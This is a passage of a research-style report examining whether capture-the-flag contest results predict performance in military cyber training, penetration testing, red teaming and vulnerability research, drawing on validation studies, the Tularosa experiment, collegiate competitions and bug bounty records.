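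The ability part correlated 0.61 with course scores and the knowledge part 0.12. The general enlistment test, on which all the candidates had done very well, correlated 0.22. Nobody knows how severe the range restriction was, so any correction is uncertain. If the spread of scores narrowed only between the 62 candidates and the 27 graduates, the corrected correlations are about 0.67 for ability and 0.14 for knowledge. If it narrowed as much as on the general enlistment test, they are about 0.87 and 0.26.

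These corrections make uncertain results look stronger than they are. With 27 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.80 for the ability part and from −0.27 to 0.48 for the knowledge part. The second interval includes the 0.37 that the American researchers measured for their knowledge test, so the two countries' results may not conflict. The conscripts also retook the test about 15 months after first taking it, and their two sets of ability scores correlated at 0.57. The ability part therefore predicted course scores, at 0.61, slightly better than it predicted the same people's results on the same questions. That is possible, but it suggests that some of the 0.61 was luck and that a second group would produce a lower figure.

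If the armed forces gave weight to the total score when they chose the conscripts, their selection may also have hidden a real relationship between scores on the knowledge part and course scores, just as the invented firm's selection hid the one between contest skill and performance.

Training may also reduce the advantage of earlier knowledge. *Cyber knowledge is here, but not evenly distributed* reports tests of students and members of the public in which the best predictors of security knowledge were a background in computer science, identifying as a gamer, and general academic ability. The top quarter on knowledge was less diverse than the top quarter on ability. If knowledge partly reflects who has had the chance to learn, a year of full-time teaching could let others catch up. The same would apply to a contest ranking of school pupils, only some of whom have a hacking club.

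The Swedish knowledge questions resemble a CTF about as little as the American ones do. The ability questions require some of the same reasoning as CTF puzzles, but don't involve attacking a computer. The outcome being predicted was again academic performance. The researchers point out that course examinations depend heavily on general intelligence, and that the knowledge part might better predict supervisors' ratings or performance in exercises. The conscripts were training for cyber defence, including detecting intrusions and looking for weaknesses, so only part of their work overlaps with an attacker's.

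### Ratings from classmates

The US Army looked beyond grades when it tried the Cyber Test on soldiers learning to run its networks. In *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test*, which uses the test's older name, Trippe, Jose and colleagues (2016) tested 1,805 future information systems operators and 314 future network operators in the first week of their course. Near the end, soldiers rated classmates, whom instructors had assigned at random, on how well they set up networks, kept them secure and found faults.

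| Group and criterion | People | Correlation with Cyber Test, as measured | After correction for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information systems operators, classmates' ratings | 1,080 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Information systems operators, grades | 524 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Network operators, classmates' ratings | 168 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Network operators, grades | 159 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

In the larger group, the test predicted classmates' opinions nearly as well as it predicted grades, although the ratings were rough. Each soldier had fewer than three raters on average, and the typical rating was 4 on a scale where 5 meant the top fifth, so most soldiers rated most of their classmates above average. Correcting for the ratings' reliability of 0.53 raises their correlation with test scores from 0.33 to about 0.45. In the smaller group, the correlation with ratings was weak enough that it could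 be due to chance.

The general enlistment test alone correlated 0.30 with classmates' ratings of the information systems operators, and adding the Cyber Test raised the correlation to 0.36. About 90% of the soldiers whose Cyber Test scores would have placed them in the top two fifths of Army applicants finished the course without an academic failure, compared with 70% of those who would have placed in the bottom fifth.

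Among the information systems operators, those with higher scores were also slightly less inclined to re-enlist in the Army (a correlation of −0.15). The researchers warn that intentions so early in a career are a poor guide to what people eventually do. Still, an employer might value a high score less if it judges recruits by what they contribute over ten years rather than only in the first.

This is better evidence about work than a final examination, because classmates had watched each other do practical tasks. But the tasks were keeping networks running and secure, and the test was still 29 multiple-choice questions, so a soldier who does both well might still be poor at attacking networks.

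### From training into service

The Army called its study longitudinal, but it followed people only to the end of the course. No published study appears to have followed people who took the Cyber Test into their later jobs. The Air Force began using the test for selection in June 2014. Applicants who had missed the usual standard for a cyber job by five percentile points or fewer could qualify with a Cyber Test score of 60 or more. The Air Force had evidence that these recruits could be expected to cope with the course, but no published evidence about how they would perform afterwards.

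The Swedish researchers planned to follow their conscripts through selection, training and service over about five years. They wanted to use ratings from colleagues and superiors, performance in exercises, and career progress as criteria, but warned that secrecy might prevent them from collecting or analysing such data. Secrecy may well be the main reason studies of military cyber staff so often cover training but not the work that follows.

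### Two studies of supervisors' ratings

Two American studies obtained supervisors' ratings of people already at work, and their findings about knowledge appear to conflict. Dreibelbis (2019), in *From C++ to Conscientiousness*, tested 139 employees in several security roles across two industries. According to the summary in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, ratings correlated 0.32 with learning orientation (the wish to master new things), 0.30 with conscientiousness, 0.29 with problem-solving, 0.23 with error detection and 0.17 with emotional stability. Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings, and professional certifications were unrelated to them.

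*Predictors of Cyber Performance* (Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues, 2020) measured the knowledge, interests, ability and personality of people in military cyber operations. Knowledge of the field and interest in physical activities were the strongest predictors of supervisors' ratings. The short conference abstract does not give the number of people studied or the size of any relationship.

The two findings may be compatible. "Strongest" is relative, so a correlation of 0.15 could be the strongest in one study and not be statistically significant among the 139 people in the other. Dreibelbis could also have missed a real effect. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, job knowledge tests had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.22 with performance. If the true correlation among these employees was also 0.22, a study of 139 people would fail to detect it about one time in four.

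If the difference is real, the most likely explanation is that the knowledge tests suited the military jobs better than the civilian ones. A single test for civilians in several roles and two industries will cover tasks that many of them never do. Military operators probably have more in common, so one test can fit them better. Hiring may also have played a part. Civilian employers usually want technical knowledge from the start, so their staff would differ less in knowledge than in conscientiousness. The armed forces train many people from scratch, so differences in knowledge may remain wider.

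The supervisors may also have judged qualities other than hacking skill. An interest in physical activities has no obvious connection with breaking into networks, and it is unclear from the abstract whether it went with better or worse ratings. If it went with better ones, the military supervisors may have been rewarding good soldiers as much as good operators, and a highly skilled CTF player could get a mediocre rating for reasons unrelated to hacking.

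Dreibelbis thought that the key to performance was persistent problem-solving, a combination of learning orientation and problem-solving skill. Difficult contest puzzles demand both, so a contest result might even be more informative to an employer than a certificate. But Dreibelbis did not measure contest results, and the employees worked in a range of security roles, with no separate result for those who attack systems. The criterion in Uhl and colleagues' study may be the closest of all to state operations, but military cyber operations include defence, and their predictors did not include a contest score either.

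*Investigating Cyber Performance*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, also studied people at work but reported much higher figures. Two measures of attention accounted for 53% to 60% of the variance in the performance of incident responders, who deal with attacks on their employer's systems. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.73 to 0.77, more than twice the revised figure of 0.33 for work samples in general. A result this high needs repeating with a new group, because an equation fitted to one set of people nearly always predicts less well for the next. Attention tests are also quite unlike CTFs, and incident response is defensive work.

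### Practical tests

The armed forces have shown some interest in tests that resemble contests more closely. In *Use of Technology-Enhanced Work Simulations for Cyber Assessment*, Coovert, Martin and colleagues (2019) suggested that the US Air Force could assess recruits with a computer game. They reviewed job documents and questioned specialists to find qualities that cyber jobs need and existing tests measure badly. Their list included persistence, adaptability, analytical thinking and deductive reasoning, which CTF players would probably say their contests reward. However, the specialists put originality and mathematical reasoning, which an ingenious cryptography puzzle tests, among the least important qualities. These findings rest on experts' opinions of what the jobs require, and many of the jobs are defensive, so they give a reason to try such a game but don't show that it would work.

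The 62 Swedish candidates also took a practical cyber test, which was probably closer to a CTF than anything else the armed forces gave them. The researchers did not report its content or results, but they warned that practical and written tests may overlap, which would reduce the gain from using both. Even if they published the results, a correlation based on 27 graduates would have the same wide margin of error as the correlations for the written test.

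Researchers who study hackers have a similar selection problem. They need participants who can find their way around a simulated network, but self-reports of skill can be unreliable and thorough testing is expensive. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) examines whether certifications or practical tests in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice, can identify suitable people. A range test has much in common with a CTF, and attacking a network in an experiment is closer to offensive work than any of the military courses are. But the test and the experiment both use simulated networks, so Robertson and Kandola's warning about criteria that resemble the test applies here too.

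## Where contest skill carries over to penetration testing and red teaming, and where it fails

Penetration tests and CTFs both involve finding flaws and exploiting them. A penetration tester must also agree with a client on what to attack, search all of it, avoid breaking it, and explain the results. A red teamer has to stay hidden as well, often for weeks. Someone who excels at CTF puzzles may never have practised these other tasks.

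Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed 12 professional testers, mostly from central Europe, about how they carry out engagements. A penetration test usually takes one or two people 5 to 10 days, and a red-team operation takes three or four people 30 days or more.

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, directly observed 132 professional red teamers as they attacked a simulated company network for two days, with a new version of the network on the second day. The network had 50 computers and 130 invented user accounts. The study tested whether attackers would be slowed down by decoys, which are fake computers that answer scans but have nothing behind them to attack. On the first day, about half the participants faced 50 decoys as well as the real computers, and about half were warned that there might be deception on the network. Everyone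 worked alone, although most were used to working in groups of two or three.

The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition is designed to resemble the job. Student teams act as consultants to a fictional company, and judges score their technical work, their reports and their conduct towards the client. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what ten teams did at the 2019 final, where they had 13 hours over two days to test a fictional bank's network.

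The table compares this competition with a typical jeopardy-style CTF. The entries are rough, because individual contests vary.

| Stage of an engagement | Does a jeopardy CTF exercise it? | Does the collegiate competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and rules | A little | Partly |
| Reconnaissance | A little | Yes |
| Finding flaws | Yes, one known flaw at a time | Yes |
| Exploitation | Yes, but crashes cost little | Yes |
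| Moving through the network | Rarely | Yes |
| Staying unseen | No | No |
| Deciding when to stop | No | Partly |
| Reporting | No | Yes |

### Scope, rules and reconnaissance

An engagement begins with an agreement about what the tester may attack and how. CTFs have rules too, but organisers build the puzzles to be attacked, so a mistake seldom harms anyone. The rules matter most in tests of industrial systems such as power plants. Happe and Cito's interviewees plan those tests closely with the client because a side effect could be catastrophic, and keeping the plant running often takes priority over thorough testing.

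Technically skilled people do not always follow rules. On the first day of the Tularosa experiment, a participant connected the attack laptop to a wireless hotspot to download more tools. Ferguson-Walter (2020) reports in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* that the researchers then added a ban on Wi-Fi to the daily briefing, and that other participants ignored the set times for lunch, breaks and finishing. A client might refuse to rehire a tester who behaved like this, but the same behaviour would not lower a CTF score unless the organisers noticed.

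Contests could measure whether attackers stay within the permitted scope. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three similar experiments with 19 or 20 skilled attackers each. Parts of the network were off limits, and firewall rules and monitoring software recorded every violation. A contest organiser could record violations in the same way and subtract points for them.

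A jeopardy puzzle usually requires little reconnaissance, because the player starts with a web address or a file and already knows where to look. A tester may start with a range of addresses that could contain hundreds of computers. Every attack that Meyers and colleagues reconstructed began with a scan for the machines on the network and the services they ran. Four of the ten teams also found secrets that the bank's fictional staff had leaked publicly, such as a password on Reddit and a private key on GitHub.

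Red teamers look for employees they might deceive, and study how the target company works so that their attacks resemble its normal traffic. CTFs offer little practice at this. Meyers and colleagues cite a study by Švábenský and colleagues, which examined almost 16,000 written CTF solutions and found that most challenges dealt with cryptography and network security and neglected human aspects such as deceiving staff.

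The difference is smaller for penetration tests, because clients often do part of the reconnaissance. They may tell the tester which technologies they use, provide accounts, and switch off firewalls that would slow the test. Most of Happe and Cito's interviewees wanted more of this help, because it leaves more time for testing. A good puzzle solver who is poor at reconnaissance could therefore still do well in many penetration tests, but would be a weaker red teamer.

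### Finding flaws

Contest skill carries over best at this stage. One interviewee told Happe and Cito that they often recognize systems from CTFs and so know how to attack them. Testers said intuition guided them to possible flaws, and they attributed it to experiences including CTFs, earlier engagements, and years spent writing software.

But CTFs sometimes feature flaws that testers rarely meet at work. Several web testers said that attacks like the one in the shop puzzle were common ten years ago but are now rare outside teaching examples, because modern programming frameworks prevent them. Web application testers spend most of their time on authorisation. They ask for accounts in each group of users, such as customers and managers, and check whether one user can reach another's data. This takes patience and an understanding of who should be allowed to see what.

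Hard reverse-engineering puzzles may resemble ordinary testing even less. Happe and Cito concluded that reverse engineering is not typical of offensive work in general, although tests of industrial equipment often require it. During an internal network test, testers normally look for missing updates, careless settings and passwords in shared files rather than unknown flaws in standard products. A contest total that includes many points for reverse engineering may be more useful for judging a candidate for vulnerability research than one for penetration testing.

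CTF players also know that every puzzle has a solution, so after ten failed attempts they can safely conclude that their approach is wrong and try another. A penetration tester has to consider that there may be nothing to find, which is a serious claim to make to a client.

The Tularosa results suggest that professionals find this judgment difficult. The researchers had deliberately left several computers open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the attacks and reports of 123 participants. Among those who faced decoys without being warned about them, equal numbers described the network as secure and as insecure. One of them doubted that there was "too much that is actually exploitable". A participant whose network had no decoys reported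 taking over every machine in the company's domain.

The decoys were partly to blame, since significantly fewer people called the network secure when there were neither decoys nor a warning. But attacks also failed often in that control group, where software that read the screen recordings found 1,121 messages reporting a failed EternalBlue attack and 235 reporting a successful one. A failed attack may mean that the computer is safe, that the tool is faulty, or that the tester has made a mistake. A CTF never tests whether someone can tell these apart and correctly conclude that a system is secure, because every puzzle contains a flaw.

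### Covering everything

A CTF player who skips a puzzle loses only its points, but a penetration tester who skips part of a system may leave the client with a flaw that a criminal later finds. The web testers in Happe and Cito's study therefore combined free exploration with checklists, and used several automated tools for the same job because no single tool found everything.

In the collegiate competition, capable teams missed many flaws that other teams found. All ten teams had qualified for the final through regional contests. Together they reported 37 different flaws, but the best team reported 18, the worst 4, and the average was just under 10. All ten found a database that still had its default password and a file server that let anyone in. Sixteen other flaws were each found by only one team, including the only database injection flaw reported. An average team would have told a client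 about roughly a quarter of the 37 flaws, and perhaps a smaller share of all the flaws present, since the researchers did not know how many the organisers had planted.

Thirteen hours is much less than the 5 to 10 days of a normal penetration test, so professionals should miss less. Some students also recognised that they had looked for the wrong thing. Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues interviewed 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 finals for *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*. A member of one team said that it might have helped to find more flaws, "even if we didn't personally need them". A client needs to know about flaws even when they don't help an attacker get further into the system.

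Red teaming is closer to a CTF in that a red team pursues one goal and doesn't have to list every flaw on the way. Someone used to searching for one path to a flag may find this more natural than working through a checklist.

### Exploiting a flaw without breaking the system

In a jeopardy CTF, a player who crashes the target usually has only a short wait, but in a company a crash may stop people from working. Happe and Cito's interviewees described some automated attacks, including EternalBlue, as too "loud" or "unstable" for the early phases of an internal network test. They would attack a vulnerable service only if they considered the risks of crashing it and being noticed acceptable.

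One Tularosa participant shows how this caution can fail. The participant tried the EternalBlue exploit on a computer, which appeared to crash. After it recovered, the participant crashed it again and wrote that they would not make another attempt. About two hours later, they returned and crashed it a third time. Ferguson-Walter interprets this as the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing plan because of the effort they have already put into it. On a real company's file server, these attempts would have interrupted service three times in one day.

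The participant knew the network was simulated and might have been more careful with a paying client. Contest results warrant caution for the same reason, because people who face no consequences for breaking things have little chance to show whether they can avoid it.

Careless contest habits do little harm in tests of custom software, because clients commonly supply a separate copy that testers are free to break. They are riskier in internal network tests and red-team operations, which normally take place on live systems. An employer hiring for this work would learn more from a contest that deducted points for each crash.

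### Moving through the network and staying unseen

A jeopardy puzzle ends when the player gets the flag, but in an internal network test the first successful break-in is often only the start. The tester searches the computer for passwords, tries them on other machines, and repeats the process until one of the passwords belongs to an administrator. The usual aim is to control Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's user accounts. Each step may be easy by itself, but it is hard to keep track of what each password and machine makes possible.

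The collegiate competition tests the skill of using one part of a network to gain access to another. A member of one team told Ducoste and colleagues that the team was underprepared for this because it had trained mostly on single machines. Anyone who had practised only on jeopardy puzzles would probably be underprepared too.

Red teamers also have to avoid detection, which neither kind of contest measures. Meyers and colleagues sorted the students' actions using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but had to leave out several categories that are central to a red-team operation. The teams started inside the network, so they did not need to break in. They had permission to be there, so they did not need to hide, and the rules forbade them to take data out.

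Ferguson-Walter makes a similar criticism of flags. A flag proves that someone reached a certain place, but not whether they did so unnoticed, could return later, or learned anything useful for the next attack. In the Tularosa study, participants were asked to imagine that they belonged to a skilled, long-term attack group and to avoid compromising its future operations. Many said they wanted to stay undetected, yet everyone who faced decoys triggered a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real computer.

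A single packet sent to a decoy triggered an alert, so an ordinary scan could set one off, and participants had little time for stealth with only a day for each network. The result still shows how easily people can break in without staying hidden. A red team would prefer to hire the player who is harder to detect, and two players with the same number of flags could differ greatly in how much detectable activity they generated.

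### Deciding when to stop

Finding a flag also shows a player that the task is finished. The Tularosa researchers first presented their experiment as a CTF but left out flags. They thought flags might give participants the wrong kind of motivation, and flags placed only on real computers would reveal which computers were decoys.

Without flags, some participants were confused because they had no clear way to tell when they were done. Part of the confusion may have come from the description they received beforehand, which promised "capture the flag style events" and may have led them to expect flags. A day may also have been too short for knowing when they were done to matter much, and the researchers were not worried that anyone would run out of things to investigate. In *Deception Tactics in Cybersecurity*, Wilkinson describes taking part in an experiment that he does not name but whose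 details match Tularosa. He recalls vague instructions and eight hours of following false leads from one empty machine to another. He blames the decoys for his lack of success and doesn't mention missing flags.

In paid work, the contract usually determines when testing stops. Two of Happe and Cito's interviewees said they often obtain an administrator's password in the first phase of an internal network test, then note it and keep looking for other ways in until the agreed time runs out. A CTF player who did this would lose time needed for the next flag. One collegiate team that gained administrator rights early told Ducoste and colleagues that it then set aside some of its other attacks.

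Meyers and colleagues could date 45 of the student teams' 98 discoveries of flaws, and 43 of those came in the first six hours of the competition. In the remaining seven hours, the teams gathered information, moved between machines and prepared attacks, but made only two more of the dated discoveries. Whether this was a mistake depends on how many flaws within their reach remained, which the teams could not know.

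Drawing on their experience, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2019) argue in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* that CTFs are not sufficient for measuring attackers' performance, thinking and psychology. The dissertation gives the reasons in more detail. Players may collect the easy flags first to win, even if they would attack a real company differently. Scoring sites immediately confirm each success, unlike real networks, and public rankings may change players' strategies.

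These claims about how contests affect behaviour are plausible, but the researchers did not compare people with and without flags, so nobody knows how large the effect is. They were also studying attackers, whereas an employer needs to rank applicants. If flags made every player faster and less careful to the same degree, a CTF would misrepresent how attackers behave but might still rank applicants correctly. It would mislead an employer only if some people changed much more than others, or if the players who gained most from speed were worse at the slower parts of the job.

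### Reporting to the client

The report is usually all that the client keeps from a penetration test. Jeopardy CTFs give no points for writing one, but it is a large part of the work in the collegiate competition. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Penetration Testing* describes how teams of six attack the network during the day, write a technical report and a presentation overnight, and present their findings the next morning. They must explain the risks to company leaders as well as engineers. Kopchak's *Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* lists professionalism and the clarity and quality of the report among the things judges score. Kopchak helps run the competition and works for a security firm, Hurricane Labs.

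Sixteen of the 18 teams that Ducoste and colleagues interviewed mentioned reporting when they discussed their performance. Organisers playing the client's staff kept entering the teams' rooms with questions, which several students found stressful. The teams also differed in how they stored evidence, which a scoring site would not have shown. One team saved screenshots in order as soon as it found something. Another put everything in one folder, and its report writer had to keep asking teammates where the evidence was.

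The students still judged findings mostly as an attacker would. All 18 teams considered the quality of their findings important, and 12 mentioned the number. But when they called a finding high in quality, the reason was nearly always that it had led to further findings. The professional guidance that Ducoste and colleagues reviewed judges a flaw by the damage it could do to the organisation, how likely an attacker is to exploit it, and what it would cost to repair. The two standards often give similar results, as with an administrator's password, but they differ for a flaw that exposes customers' records and leads nowhere else in the network.

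Three of the ten teams in the 2019 final found a similar flaw in the bank's website, which did not properly protect transfers from an account into itself. Such an error might not help an attacker take over another computer, but a bank would want to know about it.

### What testers say about contests

Happe and Cito's interviewees were mostly positive about CTFs. They said that skills carried over in both directions between contests and work. They also considered solving a puzzle, or reading someone else's solution, an efficient way to learn about a particular kind of flaw. Specialists in industrial systems disagreed and found CTFs introductory and shallow.

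All of these people test systems for a living, but the researchers looked for some of them among the finalists of public security challenges, so people who enjoy contests or did well in them are probably over-represented. These professionals also praise CTFs mainly as a way to learn, not as a way to choose between applicants.

The collegiate competition has stronger endorsements. Black Hills Information Security's *Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition Final* (2025) contrasts it with contests that involve defending networks or searching for flags. The company sells penetration tests and training, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Kopchak told RIT, a university that has hosted the final, that the most successful teams treat the event like work for a real client rather than a competition. CCSF, a college in San Francisco, claims on its student competitions page that success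 in the contest shows students are ready for employment.

The competition includes more of the job than a CTF does, which makes the claim more believable. But the college prepares students for such contests and offers no figures on how they later performed. No published study seems to have compared teams' results in the competition with their members' later work. The competition also scores teams rather than individuals, as most CTFs do.

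### What distinguishes professionals

The 126 Tularosa participants who agreed to take psychological tests did not differ significantly from college students in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or working memory. With about 126 professionals and 171 students, the comparison of fluid intelligence would usually have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation or more. If penetration testing mainly required quick reasoning, one might expect professionals to score well above other educated people on these tests.

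They described themselves as more rational in making decisions, and less inclined to put them off, than 1,919 American adults recruited online. They also had a greater need for cognition than those adults, meaning they enjoyed thinking about difficult problems more. They were less indecisive than 291 undergraduates, and more conscientious and agreeable than a large sample of internet users.

Ability may still matter in the job. College students are a selected group, and the professionals may have been tired, since they took the tests after a long day of attacking a network. Comparing averages also can't show whether the best red teamers reason better than the others. The differences in decision style could arise because the job attracts decisive people, makes people more decisive, or leads them to describe themselves that way. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that clever puzzles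 alone would distinguish future professionals from other bright students.

A better test would compare individual attackers' skills and traits with what they achieved on a realistic network. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) made a start with data from Beltz and colleagues' experiments. It reports a statistical link between attackers' answers to psychological questionnaires and their measured skill, but gives no figure for the link's strength.

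Beltz and colleagues also planned to test whether skill predicts progress. They placed participants in an "open" or an "expert" division and predicted that the experts would move faster along the most efficient route through the network. Their description of the experiments does not report whether this happened, but the data they released include participants' screening scores and records of almost everything they typed over two eight-hour days. Other researchers could therefore calculate the correlation between score and progress. If the three experiments involved 59 different people and the correlation was 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.52. That would show that the screening had some value, but not whether it was a weak test or a very good one.

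## Contest champions in vulnerability research

CTF puzzles resemble vulnerability research more than they resemble the other three jobs. In the exploitation category of a jeopardy contest, players typically receive a program without its source code. They work out what it does, find the flaw, and write code that uses the flaw to take control. Researchers do the same to commercial software, and in both cases running the exploit shows whether it works.

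A program might reserve 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but copy in however many bytes the user sends. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, where the program may keep the address of the instruction it will run next. An attacker who overwrites that address can make the program run something else. Modern systems load programs at random addresses to make this harder, so the attacker usually also has to make the program leak its location in memory. Someone who has gone through these steps in fifty contest puzzles has practised a large part of an exploit writer's job.

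### What the puzzles leave out

The program in a contest puzzle may be a few hundred lines long, while a web browser has tens of millions of lines. No one can read that much code, so a researcher has to guess which parts are likely to contain a useful flaw.

*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which Votipka and colleagues used 25 interviews to compare testers, who examine software before its release, with hackers, who examine it afterwards, and derived a process common to both. The two groups worked in similar ways but got different results, which the researchers attributed largely to experience. Interviewees had gained that experience from jobs, exercises such as CTFs, other people's bug reports, and contact with other hackers. The interviews can't show how much CTFs or any other source contributed to their skill.

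*The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a step to this process, in which the researcher chooses which software to examine. CTF players choose between puzzles too, but the organisers have already made sure that each one contains a flaw and set the reward for finding it. Professionals have to weigh the difficulty of a target against what a flaw in it would be worth. Microsoft pays up to $250,000 for a critical flaw in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines, while the Chinese internet company Tencent pays at most $6,425 for one in its own products, according to Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), an ETH Zurich study of Chinese hackers. At the 2021 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese exploit contest, nobody attempted the Xiaomi phone or the Chinese electric car because the prizes were too low. A researcher who is good at choosing targets could easily outperform one who is better at taking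 programs apart.

Researchers working on real software also go weeks without any sign of progress. A CTF player who is stuck can see on the scoreboard that other teams have solved the puzzle, but a researcher who is stuck after a month doesn't know whether the flaw is well hidden or doesn't exist.

Even after a researcher finds a flaw, it may be useless. It may crash the program without giving the attacker any control, or sit in code that outsiders cannot reach. In a browser, it may give control only of a sealed-off process, so the researcher needs a second flaw to get out. Someone else may report it first, or the developer may remove it by accident while rewriting the code around it. Puzzle designers normally spare players these problems, because a flaw that led nowhere would make a bad puzzle.

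Exploit contests include most of these difficulties, so a good result at Pwn2Own is a better sample of the job than a good result in a CTF. But the scoreboard lists only people who came with an exploit to demonstrate. Someone who spends six months looking for bugs in a phone and finds nothing normally doesn't compete.

### From contest teams to research careers

Votipka (2020) noted in the dissertation *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* that finding flaws generally required human intelligence and that qualified experts were scarce. AI systems could not yet do much of this work at the time. Employers looking for qualified experts have some reason to start with contest champions, several of whom have had distinguished careers.

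Yuki Chen has the best-documented record. He was a core member of 360 Vulcan, a research team at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, and led it at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017. Benincasa's article *From World Champions to State Assets* (2024) recounts that the team exploited Internet Explorer, Google Chrome and Adobe Flash there. Chen later reported hundreds of flaws to Microsoft, which ranked him its top outside researcher in 2019 and every year from 2021 to 2023. He left Qihoo in 2020 and founded the company Cyber Kunlun with teammates. Its Kunlun Lab won the Tianfu Cup in 2021.

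His later output fits his contest results very well. However, he already belonged to a professional research team when he entered Pwn2Own, so his employer didn't need the contest to discover him. His titles are better seen as part of his early work than as a test he passed before starting it.

Qidan He began with CTFs. He entered Zhejiang University at 15, captained its team, AAA, and at 22 won at Pwn2Own with Tencent's Keen Security Lab. He also played in the DEF CON CTF and spoke at leading security conferences. He later headed security at Pinduoduo, a large online retailer. In January 2021 he wrote that he had left because the company planned to involve him in unlawful acts against his will. Well-known researchers, including Keen's founder, publicly supported him. An employer might value such a refusal more than any title, but CTFs and exploit contests don't test whether someone would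 make one.

Yusen Chen founded AAA in 2012, in his third year at university. Two years later, AAA members and players from Tsinghua University's team, Blue Lotus, founded the security company Chaitin Tech. Chen spoke at the Black Hat security conference in 2015, aged 23, and ran Chaitin from 2016 to 2021. The company competed at Pwn2Own in 2017, and Alibaba Cloud bought it in 2019. Its main products are firewalls and software that scans for known flaws, so much of Chen's success came from running a business, which takes different skills from writing exploits.

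AAA's most famous result also came too late to predict anything about its founder. In 2020, six years after Chaitin was founded, the team shared the DEF CON CTF title as part of A\*0\*E, an alliance with two other student groups and a team from Keen.

Carnegie Mellon University's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP) is the most successful team in the history of the DEF CON CTF, with nine titles. Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie founded it in 2009 as computer science students, according to the security company Xint. An episode of ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* covers a member known as Zaratec and the CTF skills she now uses at work. PPP won its last four titles, from 2022 to 2025, in a coalition with two other teams, Maple Bacon and the security company Theori's team, The Duck. The Duck probably consists of Theori's staff, in which case some of these champions already had security jobs when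 they won.

Contests and employers are also connected in other ways. From 2016, Keen's team competed alongside 0ops, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and many of the most distinguished 0ops players later worked at Keen. The lab could watch them for whole weekends and see who solved what, which gave it far more information than a ranking. The same players might also have done well at a company unfamiliar with CTFs, or Keen might have given them time, equipment and colleagues that equally able applicants without a contest record never got.

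### A few names in the bounty data

Companies that run bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws and often publish their names. Unlike most contest results, these records show an individual's work over several years. Benincasa compiled the published reports for Google's Android and for Microsoft, and used an earlier database for Apple. He identified reports from China mainly by the employer or research team listed with each one.

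| Programme and period | Chinese reports | Share of all reports | Largest Chinese contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017–2020 | 863 | 27% | Qihoo 360, almost 60% |
| Microsoft, 2021–2023 | 783 | 18% | Cyber Kunlun, 41% |
| Android, 2017–2020 | 916 | 49% | Qihoo 360, almost 70% |
| Android, 2021–2023 | 680 | 37% | OPPO, over 40% |
| Apple, 2017–2020 | 307 | 15% | Qihoo 360, 31% |
| Apple, January 2021–January 2022 | 142 | 28% | Ant Group, 46% |

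The last column gives each company's share of the Chinese reports. These totalled 3,691, or 27% of the roughly 13,800 reports to the three programmes. Benincasa puts the first Android share at 56%, but his counts of 916 Chinese reports and 955 others give 49%. Another 14% of all reports were anonymous, nearly half of them to Apple, so the true Chinese share could be higher.

A handful of people account for much of this work. Yuki Chen reported 215 of the 314 flaws that 360 Vulcan submitted to Microsoft from 2017 to 2020, and 197 of the 319 that Cyber Kunlun submitted over the next three years. Together these are a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft in seven years. At the security company Sangfor, Zhiniang Peng contributed to 69 of 74 reports. Zinuo Han accounted for the vast majority of about 300 Android reports from the phone maker OPPO. Apple's data don't name individuals, so they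 can't be used to tell whether Chinese reports to Apple were as concentrated.

When these researchers changed jobs, their old employers submitted fewer reports and their new ones submitted more. Qihoo's submissions to Microsoft fell sharply after Chen left, while Cyber Kunlun's rose. He averaged 54 reports a year at Qihoo and 66 at his own company, which suggests that his output depended more on him than on either employer. But the United States imposed sanctions on Qihoo in May 2020, so the company might have reported less even if he had stayed. The timing of Han's move is less clear. In the ETH study, he moves directly from Qihoo to OPPO in 2020, while in Benincasa's later article he leaves Qihoo in 2019, spends a short time at Alibaba Cloud, and joins OPPO in 2021.

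Uren (2024), in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*, concludes that these elite researchers really matter. The counts support this, but they are weaker evidence that contest success predicts research output, because Benincasa did not compare individuals' contest results with their number of bug reports. Chen has won Pwn2Own titles, but Benincasa introduces Han through his bug reports and conference talks and mentions no contest result for him.

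A team's title may also reveal little about its individual members. Benincasa thinks 360 Vulcan might have had more than 40 people. If it had exactly 40, the 39 other than Chen made a total of 99 reports to Microsoft in four years, or about two and a half each. Some of them may have studied other companies' products, built tools, or helped Chen without getting credit. Still, an employer who hired a member at random because of the team's Pwn2Own record would probably not have found someone as prolific as Chen.

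A researcher with no contest record may still be skilled. One of Benincasa's anonymous sources said that large companies such as Qihoo had to merge their many research groups into a few contest teams, which left out many talented people.

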